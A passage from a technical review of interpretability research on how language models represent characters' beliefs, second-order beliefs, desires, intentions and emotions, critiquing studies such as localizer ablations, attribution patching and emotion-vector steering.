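An attention head needs some way of telling how far apart two words are. Most current models use rotary positional encoding. A head compares two vectors, a query from the current word and a key from an earlier one. Rotary encoding divides the entries of each vector into pairs and rotates every pair by

angle = p · b^(−2m/d),

where p is the word's position in the text, m is the number of the pair, d is the length of the vector and b is a large constant. After the rotation, the comparison depends on the distance between the words and not on their absolute positions. Pairs with a low m turn quickly from one word to the next, and those with a high m turn slowly.

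In models with rotary encoding, some of the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly have unusually large values. Wu and colleagues found that the weights they selected cluster at these pairs. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, for instance, the large values and the selected weights are concentrated around pairs 39 and 40.

Overwriting the weights also disturbs attention sinks. Many heads direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, which absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. At positions where the sink shifted, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. Rotary encoding itself had changed this angle by only 0.1 degrees. A wider angle means a weaker match, so more attention goes to other tokens. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas instead. More than 30% of the sinks in one layer shifted.

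None of these steps involves beliefs. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found that the large values in queries and keys are critical for understanding information given in the text, and traced them to rotary encoding. According to *Massive Activations in DroPE*, a forum post about this research, disrupting these values impairs tasks such as finding a password hidden in a long document, judging sentiment and doing mathematics, but not recalling facts. The MMLU results of Wu and colleagues fit this only in part, because accuracy held up fairly well on high-school mathematics as well as on global facts.

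The study by Wu and colleagues later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". A broader explanation fits the data better, which is that overwriting these weights makes it harder for a model to find and use what a text says. Many kinds of questions require this ability, including questions about beliefs.

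By contrast, no mask size lowered the belief-question score of Jamba-1.5-Mini, the only model in the study without rotary encoding. The reported mask raised its score from 61.8% to 63.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models without rotary encoding rely on a different mechanism. But Jamba also combines attention with state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running summary, so less of its computation depends on attention. An ordinary transformer with another kind of positional encoding would test their explanation better.

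### Localizers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use functional localizers to find brain regions involved in a particular ability. For theory of mind, they often compare brain activity as people read false-belief stories, in which someone's belief is out of date, and false-photograph stories, in which a scene has changed since someone photographed it. Both describe an outdated representation, but only the false-belief stories are about what someone thinks, so regions that respond more to them may be involved in theory of mind.

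Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this procedure to 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion weights. They borrowed only the procedure and did not compare the models' units with human neurons. A unit here is one entry of the residual stream after a given layer. The researchers averaged its activation over all the words of a story, then compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories:

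t = (mean_belief − mean_photo) / √(s²_belief/10 + s²_photo/10),

where s² is the variance between stories of the same kind. They set the 1% of units with the highest t to zero and tested the models on false-belief questions from three benchmarks.

Removing these units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random units or the 1% with the lowest t, and in some cases removing the units with the lowest t lowered it more. Jamaa and colleagues also made a localizer for mathematics by comparing hard sums with easy ones. On all three belief benchmarks, removing the mathematics units lowered accuracy more than removing the belief units did. They conclude that the method may not identify the units that a task depends on.

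These results are strong evidence against this localizer, but weaker evidence against specialised units in general. Jamaa and colleagues describe the units with the lowest t as weakly active, but the formula gives the lowest values to units that respond much less to belief stories than to photograph stories. Because activations can be negative, a unit that signals a belief by becoming strongly negative would end up in the control group, and removing that group could do just as much damage.

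Ten stories of each kind are also very few for choosing among hundreds of thousands of units. Even if no unit really distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance. Many of the selected units may therefore have had no stable connection with beliefs.

Subtracting responses to the photograph stories may also remove the units the researchers are looking for. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with stories that vary what someone believes and what is true. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation still matched the world, and affected the answer in the same way for beliefs and photographs. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word. If other models work like this, a localizer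 that subtracts responses to one kind of story from responses to the other would miss the heads that separate belief from reality, because they respond similarly to both. It might instead select units that respond to people or to verbs such as "thinks".

### A larger localizer study

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, February 2026) avoids two of these problems. The researchers used 100 stories per condition and ranked units by the absolute value of t. They also recorded activations at the last token before the answer instead of averaging over the story. They mainly wanted to find out whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony.

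Researchers used GPT-5 to write four sets of stories based on material from brain-imaging studies. The stories covered false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility. The researchers then ablated up to 1% of the units in 20 models and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of the least selective units.

Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on a log-odds scale, a drop of between five and six percentage points for a model with 70% accuracy. Removing the least selective units, as a control, did about three-quarters as much damage. The difference was 0.06, or a little over one point for the same model. On pragmatics tasks, removing the selected units lowered performance by 0.30, which was 0.07 more than the control. Both differences were statistically credible, and Tsvilodub and colleagues regard them as suggestive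 evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share units.

The stories about false beliefs and economic games account for most of this result. With the other two sets, removing the selected units hurt performance no more than removing the control units. The game stories gave the clearest effect, 0.49 beyond the control, and have the best-matched design. In one, a technical fault turns a generous offer to Ben into an offer of one euro, which Ben rejects. The same story is paired with either a question about what Ben believes or a question about how much money he ends up with, so a difference in the story's wording can't explain which units were selected. However, removing these units also worsened performance on general language tests, by 0.36. Across all the localizers, the researchers found no credible drop on the language tests, but they could not show that performance fell more on pragmatics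 than on language in general.

They also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, which requires a model to report what is in each of several boxes. For most localizers, including those based on false beliefs and games, performance fell more on this task than on theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on analogies fell less or showed a different pattern. The selected units may therefore help the model track which thing goes with which, much as the lookbacks in CausalToM do, whether or not the question is about someone's belief.

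### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

A localizer selects units whose activity differs between two kinds of story, but that difference may not affect the answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The neurons they selected from are the hidden units in the part of each layer that processes each word position separately.

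Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly and have opposite answers. For example, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, and the model has to say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues scored each neuron with a method called attribution patching:

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂M/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation in the original version, zᵢ′ is its activation in the alternative version, and M is the margin by which the model favors the right answer. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two versions and the answer is sensitive to that activation. The product approximates the result of an interchange intervention on that neuron, and a researcher can calculate it for all neurons at once.

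The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested them on every other task by replacing their activations with those from the version with the opposite answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
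| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop a modular organisation like that of the human brain. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, which had the smallest within-domain effect and was the only one of the four domains where the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Neurons from other domains also lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as social neurons did.

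The size of the effect depends on the intervention. Replacing activations with those from the opposite version pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while setting them to zero only removes their contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacement lowered accuracy within the social domain by 5.6 points and zeroing lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.6 in other domains. Localizer studies set units to zero, so their results are not directly comparable with the figure of 7.9.

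Social tasks tended to share neurons. On average, two social tasks shared 8.6% of all the neurons selected for either one, compared with 3.0% for a social task and a task from another domain. If the two sets are equal in size, an overlap of 8.6% means that about one in six of each task's neurons is also selected for the other. This is more than chance would produce, but most of the top neurons for each social task are not shared.

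Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might lead a model to use the same neurons for them. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped tasks by the similarity of their text, and these groups matched the four domains much less well than groups based on shared neurons. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small model that failed nearly all the reasoning tasks, and found no clear separation between the three reasoning domains. Similar wording still seems to explain part of the overlap in neurons. The effect of belonging to the same domain was 0.38 or more after controlling for simple measures of word similarity, but only 0.14 after controlling for the similarity of whole sentences.

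| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for selection | More active for beliefs than for photographs | Activity differs in either direction | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Share ablated | 1% of residual-stream units | Up to 1% of residual-stream units | 0.1% of neurons inside the layers |
| Replacement | Zero | Zero | Activation from the opposite version |
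| Main comparison | Random units and units with the lowest t | Least selective units | Neurons for tasks in other domains |
| Test tasks | False beliefs | Many kinds of social task | Emotions, goals, relationships, norms and one belief task |

The share of units replaced also affects how specific the damage is. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 0.05% of neurons did 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it, while replacing the top 5% did only 2.6 times as much. Removing the 1% of residual-stream units that a localizer selects may therefore damage so many functions at once that any specialised units among that 1% are hard to detect.

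Han and colleagues' positive result is consistent with Jamaa and colleagues' negative one because the two studies tested different abilities. None of the nine social tasks contains a false belief. In the only one about beliefs, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model must choose whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali's belief matches the facts in both versions, so a model could answer from the candle's location alone.

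Researchers could apply the same method to false beliefs. They would find the top neurons for pairs of false-belief and true-belief stories, and separately for pairs of outdated and accurate photographs, then ablate each set and test the model on both kinds of question. If Sahin's account is right, the two sets of neurons should overlap heavily, and removing either one should impair answers about photographs as much as answers about beliefs.

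## Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Most of the experiments so far concern first-order beliefs. A second-order belief, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look, adds a second person's view. Each further person adds another level, so "Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the crate" describes a third-order belief. A network that tracks first-order beliefs might use the same mechanism for higher-order beliefs, or it might need a new one.

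### A story with three different answers

*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story in which first-order belief, second-order belief and reality all differ. Murat puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. Later, while both children are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand.

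| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate? (reality) | TV stand |
| Where will Murat look for it? (first-order belief) | Toy box |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look? (second-order belief) | Drawer |

With only two locations, at least two of these answers would have to be the same. For example, if the mother never came in, the chocolate would still be in the toy box, and someone who answered "toy box" could be reporting either reality or Murat's belief.

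The third location lets researchers see which mistake people make. Arslan and colleagues tested 72 children aged five and six, and only 17% of their answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were "toy box" and 29% were the true location. Children who answered "toy box" might have been thinking of either Murat's belief or Ayla's, because both believe the chocolate is there. A fourth location would distinguish the two beliefs, for instance if Ayla moved the chocolate again after Murat had gone.

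### Three possible designs

A network could work out where Ayla thinks Murat will look in at least three ways:

- **One operation applied twice.** The network first works out which events Ayla knows about, which leaves out Murat at the window. It then works out what Murat would believe if only those events had happened.
- **A separate store for each order.** One part of the activations holds what people believe, and another holds what people think others believe.
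- **One-level machinery reused.** The network holds "drawer" in the same value slot as any other attributed value, and treats "what Ayla thinks Murat thinks" as one more viewpoint to select. Steele and colleagues favour this design.

An interchange intervention can test some of the differences. Suppose a researcher trains a subspace to control first-order answers and then swaps its contents during a second-order question. The answer should stay the same if each order has its own store, and change under the other two designs.

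A researcher has to look for the intermediate step to tell those two apart. If the network applies one operation twice, some activations should represent what Ayla believes happened. Replacing them with activations from a story in which she notices Murat should change the second-order answer from "drawer" to "toy box". It should also change the answer to the question "Does Ayla know that Murat saw her?" from "no" to "yes", whereas a swap that transferred only the final answer would leave that answer unchanged.

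### The value slot and the router at second order

Steele and colleagues report second-order experiments in the appendices to their July 2026 paper and describe them as preliminary. Their main test uses the stories in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The order of the two clauses is random. They used 200 stories for each open model and 60 for each commercial one.

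Without extra help, base models with up to 32 billion weights failed by giving the true colour, and so did instruction-tuned models with fewer than about 7 billion. Larger tuned models passed. A second test used stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 94% and 97% on the two kinds of story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on the first kind but only 57% to 65% on the second, where its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 points depending on which location the story mentioned first. It was therefore mostly guessing by position, so passing one kind of story is weak evidence of what a model of this size can do.

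A more basic limitation of both kinds of story is that the second character is right about what the first believes. A model could ignore Anna, report Ben's belief and score 100%. The same problem affects the evidence that base models can handle second-order beliefs when a prompt leads them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Both steps have the same answer, so the model could copy the answer from the first step.

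Steele and colleagues tested the value slot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A subspace trained on first-order answers had 90% as much control over second-order answers as it had over first-order ones. For a subspace trained on second-order answers and tested on first-order ones, the figure was 100%. They conclude that the model writes second-order beliefs into the same slot it uses for first-order beliefs.

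This is weak evidence against separate stores. The test apparently used stories with two colours, because the only model the researchers found that could handle three values was not the one tested. In the two-colour stories, the first- and second-order questions have the same answer. The slot also controls answers about reality, so it may encode only which colour a word names. Changing that would also change the input to any later second-order store.

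The router test used better stories, in which deception gave the nested belief a different value from the first-order one. For example, a cup might be red while Ben believes it is green and convinces Anna that he thinks it is blue. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, given solved examples, one router selected the nested belief and another selected the first-order belief. Neither had any effect when used in place of the other, and neither carried over the donor's colour.

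The finding that nested belief "reuses the slot but not the router" combines one result from a tuned 7-billion-parameter model with another from a base 14-billion-parameter model, and no single model has been shown to produce both. The appendix also doesn't state how many test stories were used for either swap.

Finding a separate router for nested beliefs doesn't show whether the model applies one operation twice. Training isolates what distinguishes "Anna thinks Ben thinks" from "Ben thinks", so it may leave out any part that the two share. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether a nested router consists of simpler parts. One test would be to train one router for Anna's beliefs and another for Ben's, then check whether some combination of them selects what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

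The companion paper also found the same pattern in nested contexts that involve no belief about a belief.

| Nested context | Model families | Transfer between value slots | Effect of one router in place of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painting of a photograph | 2 | 93% | 0% |
| A photograph of a painting | 2 | 89% | At most 2% |
| A painting within someone's belief | 3 | 97% | At most 2% |

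These results have been replicated in more than one model family, which makes the second-order result more plausible. They also suggest that the extra router relates to nested descriptions in general, not to reasoning about minds. For a belief within a belief, the companion paper tested only the models' answers.

### Whether models work through one person at a time

The wording of a question can overstate how many steps it requires. You and colleagues therefore count the separate events that settle its successive parts. For the question about Ayla and Murat, they would look for the last event that settled Ayla's own belief, which is her moving the chocolate, and the last event that settled what she thinks Murat believes, which is his putting it in the drawer. For a question with k levels, the effective order is

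r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|,

where sⱼ is the event that settles the first j levels and the bars mean that repeated events count only once. Here r is 2. If Ayla had noticed Murat at the window, her moving the chocolate would have settled both parts and r would be 1, although the question would still mention two beliefs.

Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, have an effective order of four. Behavioural tests still cover higher orders of belief than experiments on mechanisms do. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order inferences, although You and colleagues found no question in that test with an effective order above three.

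You et al. wrote new questions whose effective order matches their wording and used them to study errors in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the belief of the last person named, which would be "toy box" in the chocolate story. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, such as one that stopped after the second person.

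The researchers then examined 214 such errors in Gemma and 187 in Qwen by stopping the question and answer from attending to one paragraph at a time. In 81% of the Gemma errors and 90% of the Qwen errors, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect on the answer. Hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference, so the models were using evidence relevant to the simpler question.

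In third-order questions, information moves straight from each name to the last word, according to You and colleagues. They swapped activations at each word and layer between questions that differed in one person. The changed person's information reached the last word at similar layers whether the name came first, second or third. Swaps at the other names had little effect, apart from a weak signal at later names when the first person changed. These results count against information passing from one name to the next, as it might if the network worked through the people one at a time. In that case, the activations at "Ben" could come to represent Ben as Amy sees him.

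Both this result and the small effect of hiding the paragraphs that settled only the intermediate beliefs fit a single lookup better than a chain of steps. But You et al. don't rule out intermediate nested representations, for two reasons. They hid each paragraph only from the question and answer, so a model could still have used it while processing later paragraphs and carried an intermediate belief forward. Many of the correct answers may also have come from shortcuts. On questions beyond first order, Gemma and Qwen were right 64% and 56% of the time when a simpler question had the same answer, but both were right only 10% of the time when it didn't.

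If a model reuses its one-level machinery, it can't just look up each person's own beliefs in turn. In the chocolate story, that would mean finding when Ayla last updated her belief and then checking what Murat believed at that moment. This would give the wrong answer, "toy box", because Murat was watching. A study by You and colleagues tested a similar procedure in a program that answers questions from a model's notes on who saw what. The procedure was 39.9 points less accurate than a search for what each person thinks the next one knows. The program is separate from the network, but the result shows that reuse works only if something in the network represents Ayla's view of Murat, not just Murat's own view.

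### Second-order questions about videos

The GridToM videos in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* also come with second-order questions. A white character moves from a red room to a purple one while a yellow character is in a green room. The model has to say which room the white character believes the yellow character thinks the white one is in.

In one false-belief version, the white character sees that the green door is closed, but the yellow character opens it at that moment and sees the white character leave. The right answer is "red", although the yellow character knows about the move. In the other version, the white character sees an open door just as the yellow character closes it, so the right answer is "purple", although the yellow character still believes "red". A model that answered with the yellow character's own belief would get both versions wrong, so these items separate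 first-order from second-order belief, unlike the two-colour stories about Anna and Ben. But each question offers only two of the three rooms as answers, and a model that always gave the true location would get one version right.

The study trained probes on attention heads to distinguish correct from incorrect statements about what the white character thinks the yellow one believes. The probes' accuracy varied between models. These probes might detect only that a statement is correct, whether the belief is first-order or second-order. Testing first-order probes on these items without retraining would be more informative, because the first-order and second-order questions have opposite answers.

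Steering gives little further evidence. It raised the share of pairs in which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right from 0.2% to 10.2% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 15.4% to 24.2% in Qwen2-VL, but both results are still below the 25% expected from independent guesses. The answers printed with the study's true-belief examples also appear to be reversed. For example, when the white character sees that the yellow one's door is open, the listed answer is "red". People scored 99.9% on these items, so the mistake may be only in the printed examples.

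### Networks that have seen only first-order questions

Training a network from scratch offers another way to test whether second-order beliefs need a separate mechanism. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained a transformer with 370 million weights on Sally–Anne stories followed only by first-order questions. It learned to answer these almost perfectly. On stories with three containers, where random guessing would score 33%, it scored between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 46% and 69% on third-order ones, depending on how complex the stories were.

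The network was not trained on second-order questions, so any success on them must come from something it learned for first-order ones. It could be reusing the mechanism for first-order questions or applying one operation twice. Wang and Wang did not look inside the network to find out which.

A network may also have reached these scores in a simpler way, by ignoring one of the names and answering the first-order question. That answer would often be right, because people in a story often share the same belief. This shortcut would work about equally well with three or four containers, as long as the characters agreed equally often. Wang and Wang found that second-order accuracy hardly changed when they added a fourth container, although random guessing would then be right only 25% of the time. Scoring only the questions whose answer differs from every character's own belief would show whether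 the network does more than answer first-order questions.

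## Characters' desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge

Besides having a belief about the milk, Noor wants to serve a cappuccino to a customer who asked for oat milk, and she intends to use what is in the pitcher. She may or may not know about the swap. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) uses the ATOMS scheme from psychology, which divides theory of mind into seven areas: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. Most studies of how language models represent these areas internally concern beliefs, but several have looked for desires, intentions and emotions.

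### Why these states need their own tests

A false-belief story works because a belief can be false. A desire has no truth value: the world can satisfy it or frustrate it, but can't make it incorrect. A test for desires therefore has to vary what a character wants while the facts and her beliefs stay the same. The Noor story does not do this. She wants oat milk in both versions, so a statement about the pitcher matches her desire exactly when it is false. With d as +1 for a statement that matches her desire and −1 for one that does not, and w as the oracle label,

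d = −w.

A probe could get every desire label right by reversing the oracle label. For the same reason, steering against the oracle direction in this story could push a model towards the drink Noor wants as well as the one she wrongly believes is there.

*Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* defines intentions as choices with commitment, usually tied to concrete actions. A model might therefore name an intention just by describing the action. Psychologists use failed attempts to separate intentions from actions. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, toddlers watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart, then pulled it apart themselves, which they would not have done by copying the adult's movements.

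Knowledge requires that a belief be true and that the character had access to the fact. With s as +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she did not, she knows that a statement is true only when

w + s − 1 > 0.

A linear probe can use the two separate cues to label knowledge correctly in all four cells, but with the same cues it can reach at most 75% accuracy on belief. High accuracy on knowledge is therefore weaker evidence than high accuracy on belief. In a stricter story, Noor would miss the swap but wrongly think she had originally poured almond milk. Her belief about what the pitcher contains would then be true only by luck, so she would not know it.

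### Which words affect a belief direction

The direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false" is sensitive to the words for the character's desire, as well as to those for her first action, the event and whether she noticed it. Zhu and colleagues measured this by projecting each head's output x onto the direction θ and calculating how much the result depended on every token in the story:

gₜ = ‖∂(x·θ)/∂eₜ‖,

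where eₜ is the vector for token t before the first layer. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity explains why the direction also affected answers about actions, since all their tasks depend on these facts.

Noor's desire is a surprising item on this list. It helps predict what she will do, but her belief follows from her first action, the swap and whether she saw it. The direction may therefore contain something besides belief. A simpler possibility is that the sentence about her desire is also the first to mention oat milk. Researchers could rewrite the story so that Noor wants almond milk but pours oat milk by mistake, without noticing. If the direction followed only the drink she wants, it would then point to almond milk.

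The gradients measure sensitivity to words, so they don't show that the model represents the desire. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on statements about what a character will do, and found directions similar to the ones for belief. These probes don't show a representation of desire either, because each BigToM story keeps the desire fixed, so the action follows from the belief.

### Reading what negotiators want

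In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) used conversations between real people to look for representations of the speakers' desires inside a language model. In one collection, two people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In another, a buyer and a seller bargain over used goods. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations at the last token of each conversation. They also trained a decoder, a second language model that receives the first model's activations for the whole conversation and answers questions about the speakers.

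| Llama-3 8B, middle layer | Linear probe | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| First camper's priorities | 10% | 62% |
| Second camper's priorities | 23% | 70% |
| Both campers' priorities | 2% | 46% |
| Seller's price (R²) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Buyer's price (R²) | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Across three model sizes and three depths, the linear probes averaged 16% accuracy for the first camper, 20% for the second and 3% for both. If a correct answer requires ranking all three items, random guessing would score 17% for one camper and 3% for both, so the linear probes found almost nothing about the campers' desires.

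Jafari and colleagues conclude that a single activation vector does not hold enough of the information. But the decoder is a language model trained on this task, so it could recover the words of the conversation and infer the desires itself. The high scores on prices are especially hard to interpret, because speakers sometimes state their price outright. The decoder's answers were also inconsistent. On a third dataset, it got a speaker's belief, desire and intention all correct in only 15% of cases. People managed 44%, so the labels are partly ambiguous.

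*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) used an untrained copy of the model as the decoder. This removes the concern about training but not the one about rereading the text. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct identified the first negotiator's mental states, on its own and from the activations of three layers.

| | Model's own answers | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 40% | 37% | 41% | 2% |
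| Belief | 20% | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| Intention | 18% | 13% | 14% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. However, activations in those layers still mostly represent individual words. The decoder probably rereads the conversation from these activations, which would explain why its scores are so close to the model's own. The low scores in layer 24 may only mean that the decoder can't use activations from so late in the network.

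The paper also describes intentions as consistently harder to decode than beliefs and desires. This holds for the negotiations but not for a collection of persuasion dialogues, where the layer-0 decoder identified the persuaded person's intention in 88% of cases and their belief in 58%.

### Changing desires and intentions

Jafari and colleagues used remarks from real negotiations to test whether such information affects what a model writes. They adjusted the model's internal representation of the preceding conversation so that it better reflected a particular desire (such as a high need for water), intention, or belief about the other person's desires. Three commercial language models then judged whether the altered or the original model's next remark was closer to what the person actually said. The altered model won 63% to 67% of the comparisons that had a winner, depending on model size.

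The intention label came from the remark that the model was trying to match. A model given the information "this remark shows empathy" should write a closer match whether or not it normally represents intentions. A useful comparison would be to put the same information in the prompt. Another would be to change one negotiator's desire and check that the model's answers about the other negotiator's desire stay the same.

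Li and colleagues noted that a model can correctly answer that its partner wants firewood, yet offer water when told only to negotiate. They trained small additions to the early layers so that the decoder would answer questions about mental states correctly, then had the decoder write replies from the improved activations. Human judges rated from 0 to 1 how well the replies took account of the partner's mental state.

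| Method, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Human rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.165 |
| Prompt to infer mental states first | 0.275 |
| Similar training, but also in all the decoder's layers | 0.310 |
| Training in the early layers only | 0.485 |

The improvement fits van Duijn and colleagues' view that the link between a model's representations and its planning of actions is brittle. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because the training may have created the information it made readable. Accuracy on the first negotiator's desire in layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. On the persuader's desire, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 51% to 99%, but Qwen2.5 already scored 98% before the training, so the correct answer may hardly vary between examples.

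### Emotions and whose they are

Linear probes work much better for emotions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on event descriptions whose writers had reported how they felt. The collection contains 6,800 descriptions and covers 13 emotions, but the researchers analysed only the descriptions on which the model agreed with the writer about the emotion. Probe accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B.

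The researchers then replaced activations at the last token with those from a description of a different emotion. Replacing the attention heads' output transferred the emotion only in a few middle layers, 9 to 11 in the same model. These layers were not critical for a control task with similar syntax.

They also steered Llama 3.2 1B along directions for appraisals, the judgements about a situation that produce emotions according to one psychological theory. Strengthening the judgement that the person caused the event changed the model's answer from sadness to guilt, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the model uses appraisals to name an emotion. But each description labels only one person's emotion, so the experiment can't show whether the model keeps two people's emotions apart.

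Anthropic researchers studied this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. The vector for an emotion e was

v(e) = (average activation in stories about e) − (average over all emotions).

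They also removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral conversations.

Each of 16 short texts described two people feeling different emotions. When the text referred back to one of them, the activation of that person's emotion vector rose in the later layers, while the activation of the other's stayed low. This resembles the lookbacks in CausalToM, in which the model retrieves an attribute when the attribute is needed. The test measured activations without changing them.

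Sofroniew and colleagues then generated conversations in which the human and the AI assistant had independently chosen emotions, and extracted four sets of directions.

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Current speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Current speaker |

The two sets of directions for the current speaker were very similar, as were the two for the other speaker. But the current-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker directions. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the characters "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model thus represents another speaker's emotion separately from the current speaker's. The researchers found no special direction for the assistant's own emotion, though they note that their methods could have missed one. The other-speaker directions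 also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they may not represent only what the other speaker feels.

The original emotion vectors don't always follow the speaker's feelings either. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector while the model was still reading the user's words. The vector reflected the danger rather than the user's mood, which is the emotional counterpart of world-state leakage.

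Sofroniew and colleagues tested a probe that identified a speaker's lasting emotional state from 15 options. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across five kinds of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance, and was 76% when the speaker hid the emotion. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. They suspect that it had learned peculiarities of its training dialogues, which would make its accuracy misleading. Researchers could also test belief probes on ordinary documents.

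Steering with the story-based vectors changes the model's answers. Adding a vector while the model completed "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely. Adding one while it completed "I feel" had the same effect and also made related emotions more likely. The same vector therefore affects both the emotions the model attributes to someone else and how the assistant describes itself. Neither prompt includes a second person with a different emotion, so the effect could come from a general emotional tone.

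Hollowell (2026) replicated part of this work in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeating the extraction on the base version of Gemma-2-27B with 205,200 new stories. The main axis of the vectors again correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are, at 0.72 compared with 0.81 for Claude. Hollowell did not count the second axis, emotional intensity, as replicated. At least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to tokens that express no concept, which is a reason to be careful about labelling a vector by its strongest examples. The replication did not include steering or the comparison between speakers. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports successful steering in several languages, but it concerns the emotion of a text, not of a particular character.

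### Knowledge, and a comparison with belief

The CausalToM stories come closest to testing characters' knowledge, because their characters either have the right information or have none. The visibility swap that changed "unknown" to the name of a drink therefore changed whether the model treated a character as informed. But the model might simply answer "unknown" when its lookup finds no drink. The "world knowledge" heads that Wang and colleagues found concern facts the model has learned, not what a character knows.

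Tsvilodub and colleagues chose their localizer stories to cover all seven ATOMS areas, but their results can't be attributed to any single mental state. The economic games, which gave the clearest effect, involve desires and emotions as well as beliefs. The stories about moral responsibility, which involve intentions and knowledge, had no more effect than the control.

| State | Reading activations | Changing activations | A simpler explanation |
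|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Linear probes succeed in some models | Swaps produce specific predicted answers | Separate cues, or general binding |
| Desire | Linear probes near chance, decoders better | Training changes replies | The decoder infers it from the text |
| Intention | Decoders, with very uneven accuracy | Training changes replies | The model recognises the kind of remark |
| Emotion | Linear probes succeed in many models | Patching and steering change the emotion named | The tone of the situation, whoever feels it |
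| Knowledge | Two cues are enough for a perfect linear probe | Swaps change "unknown" to a drink | A lookup that finds nothing |

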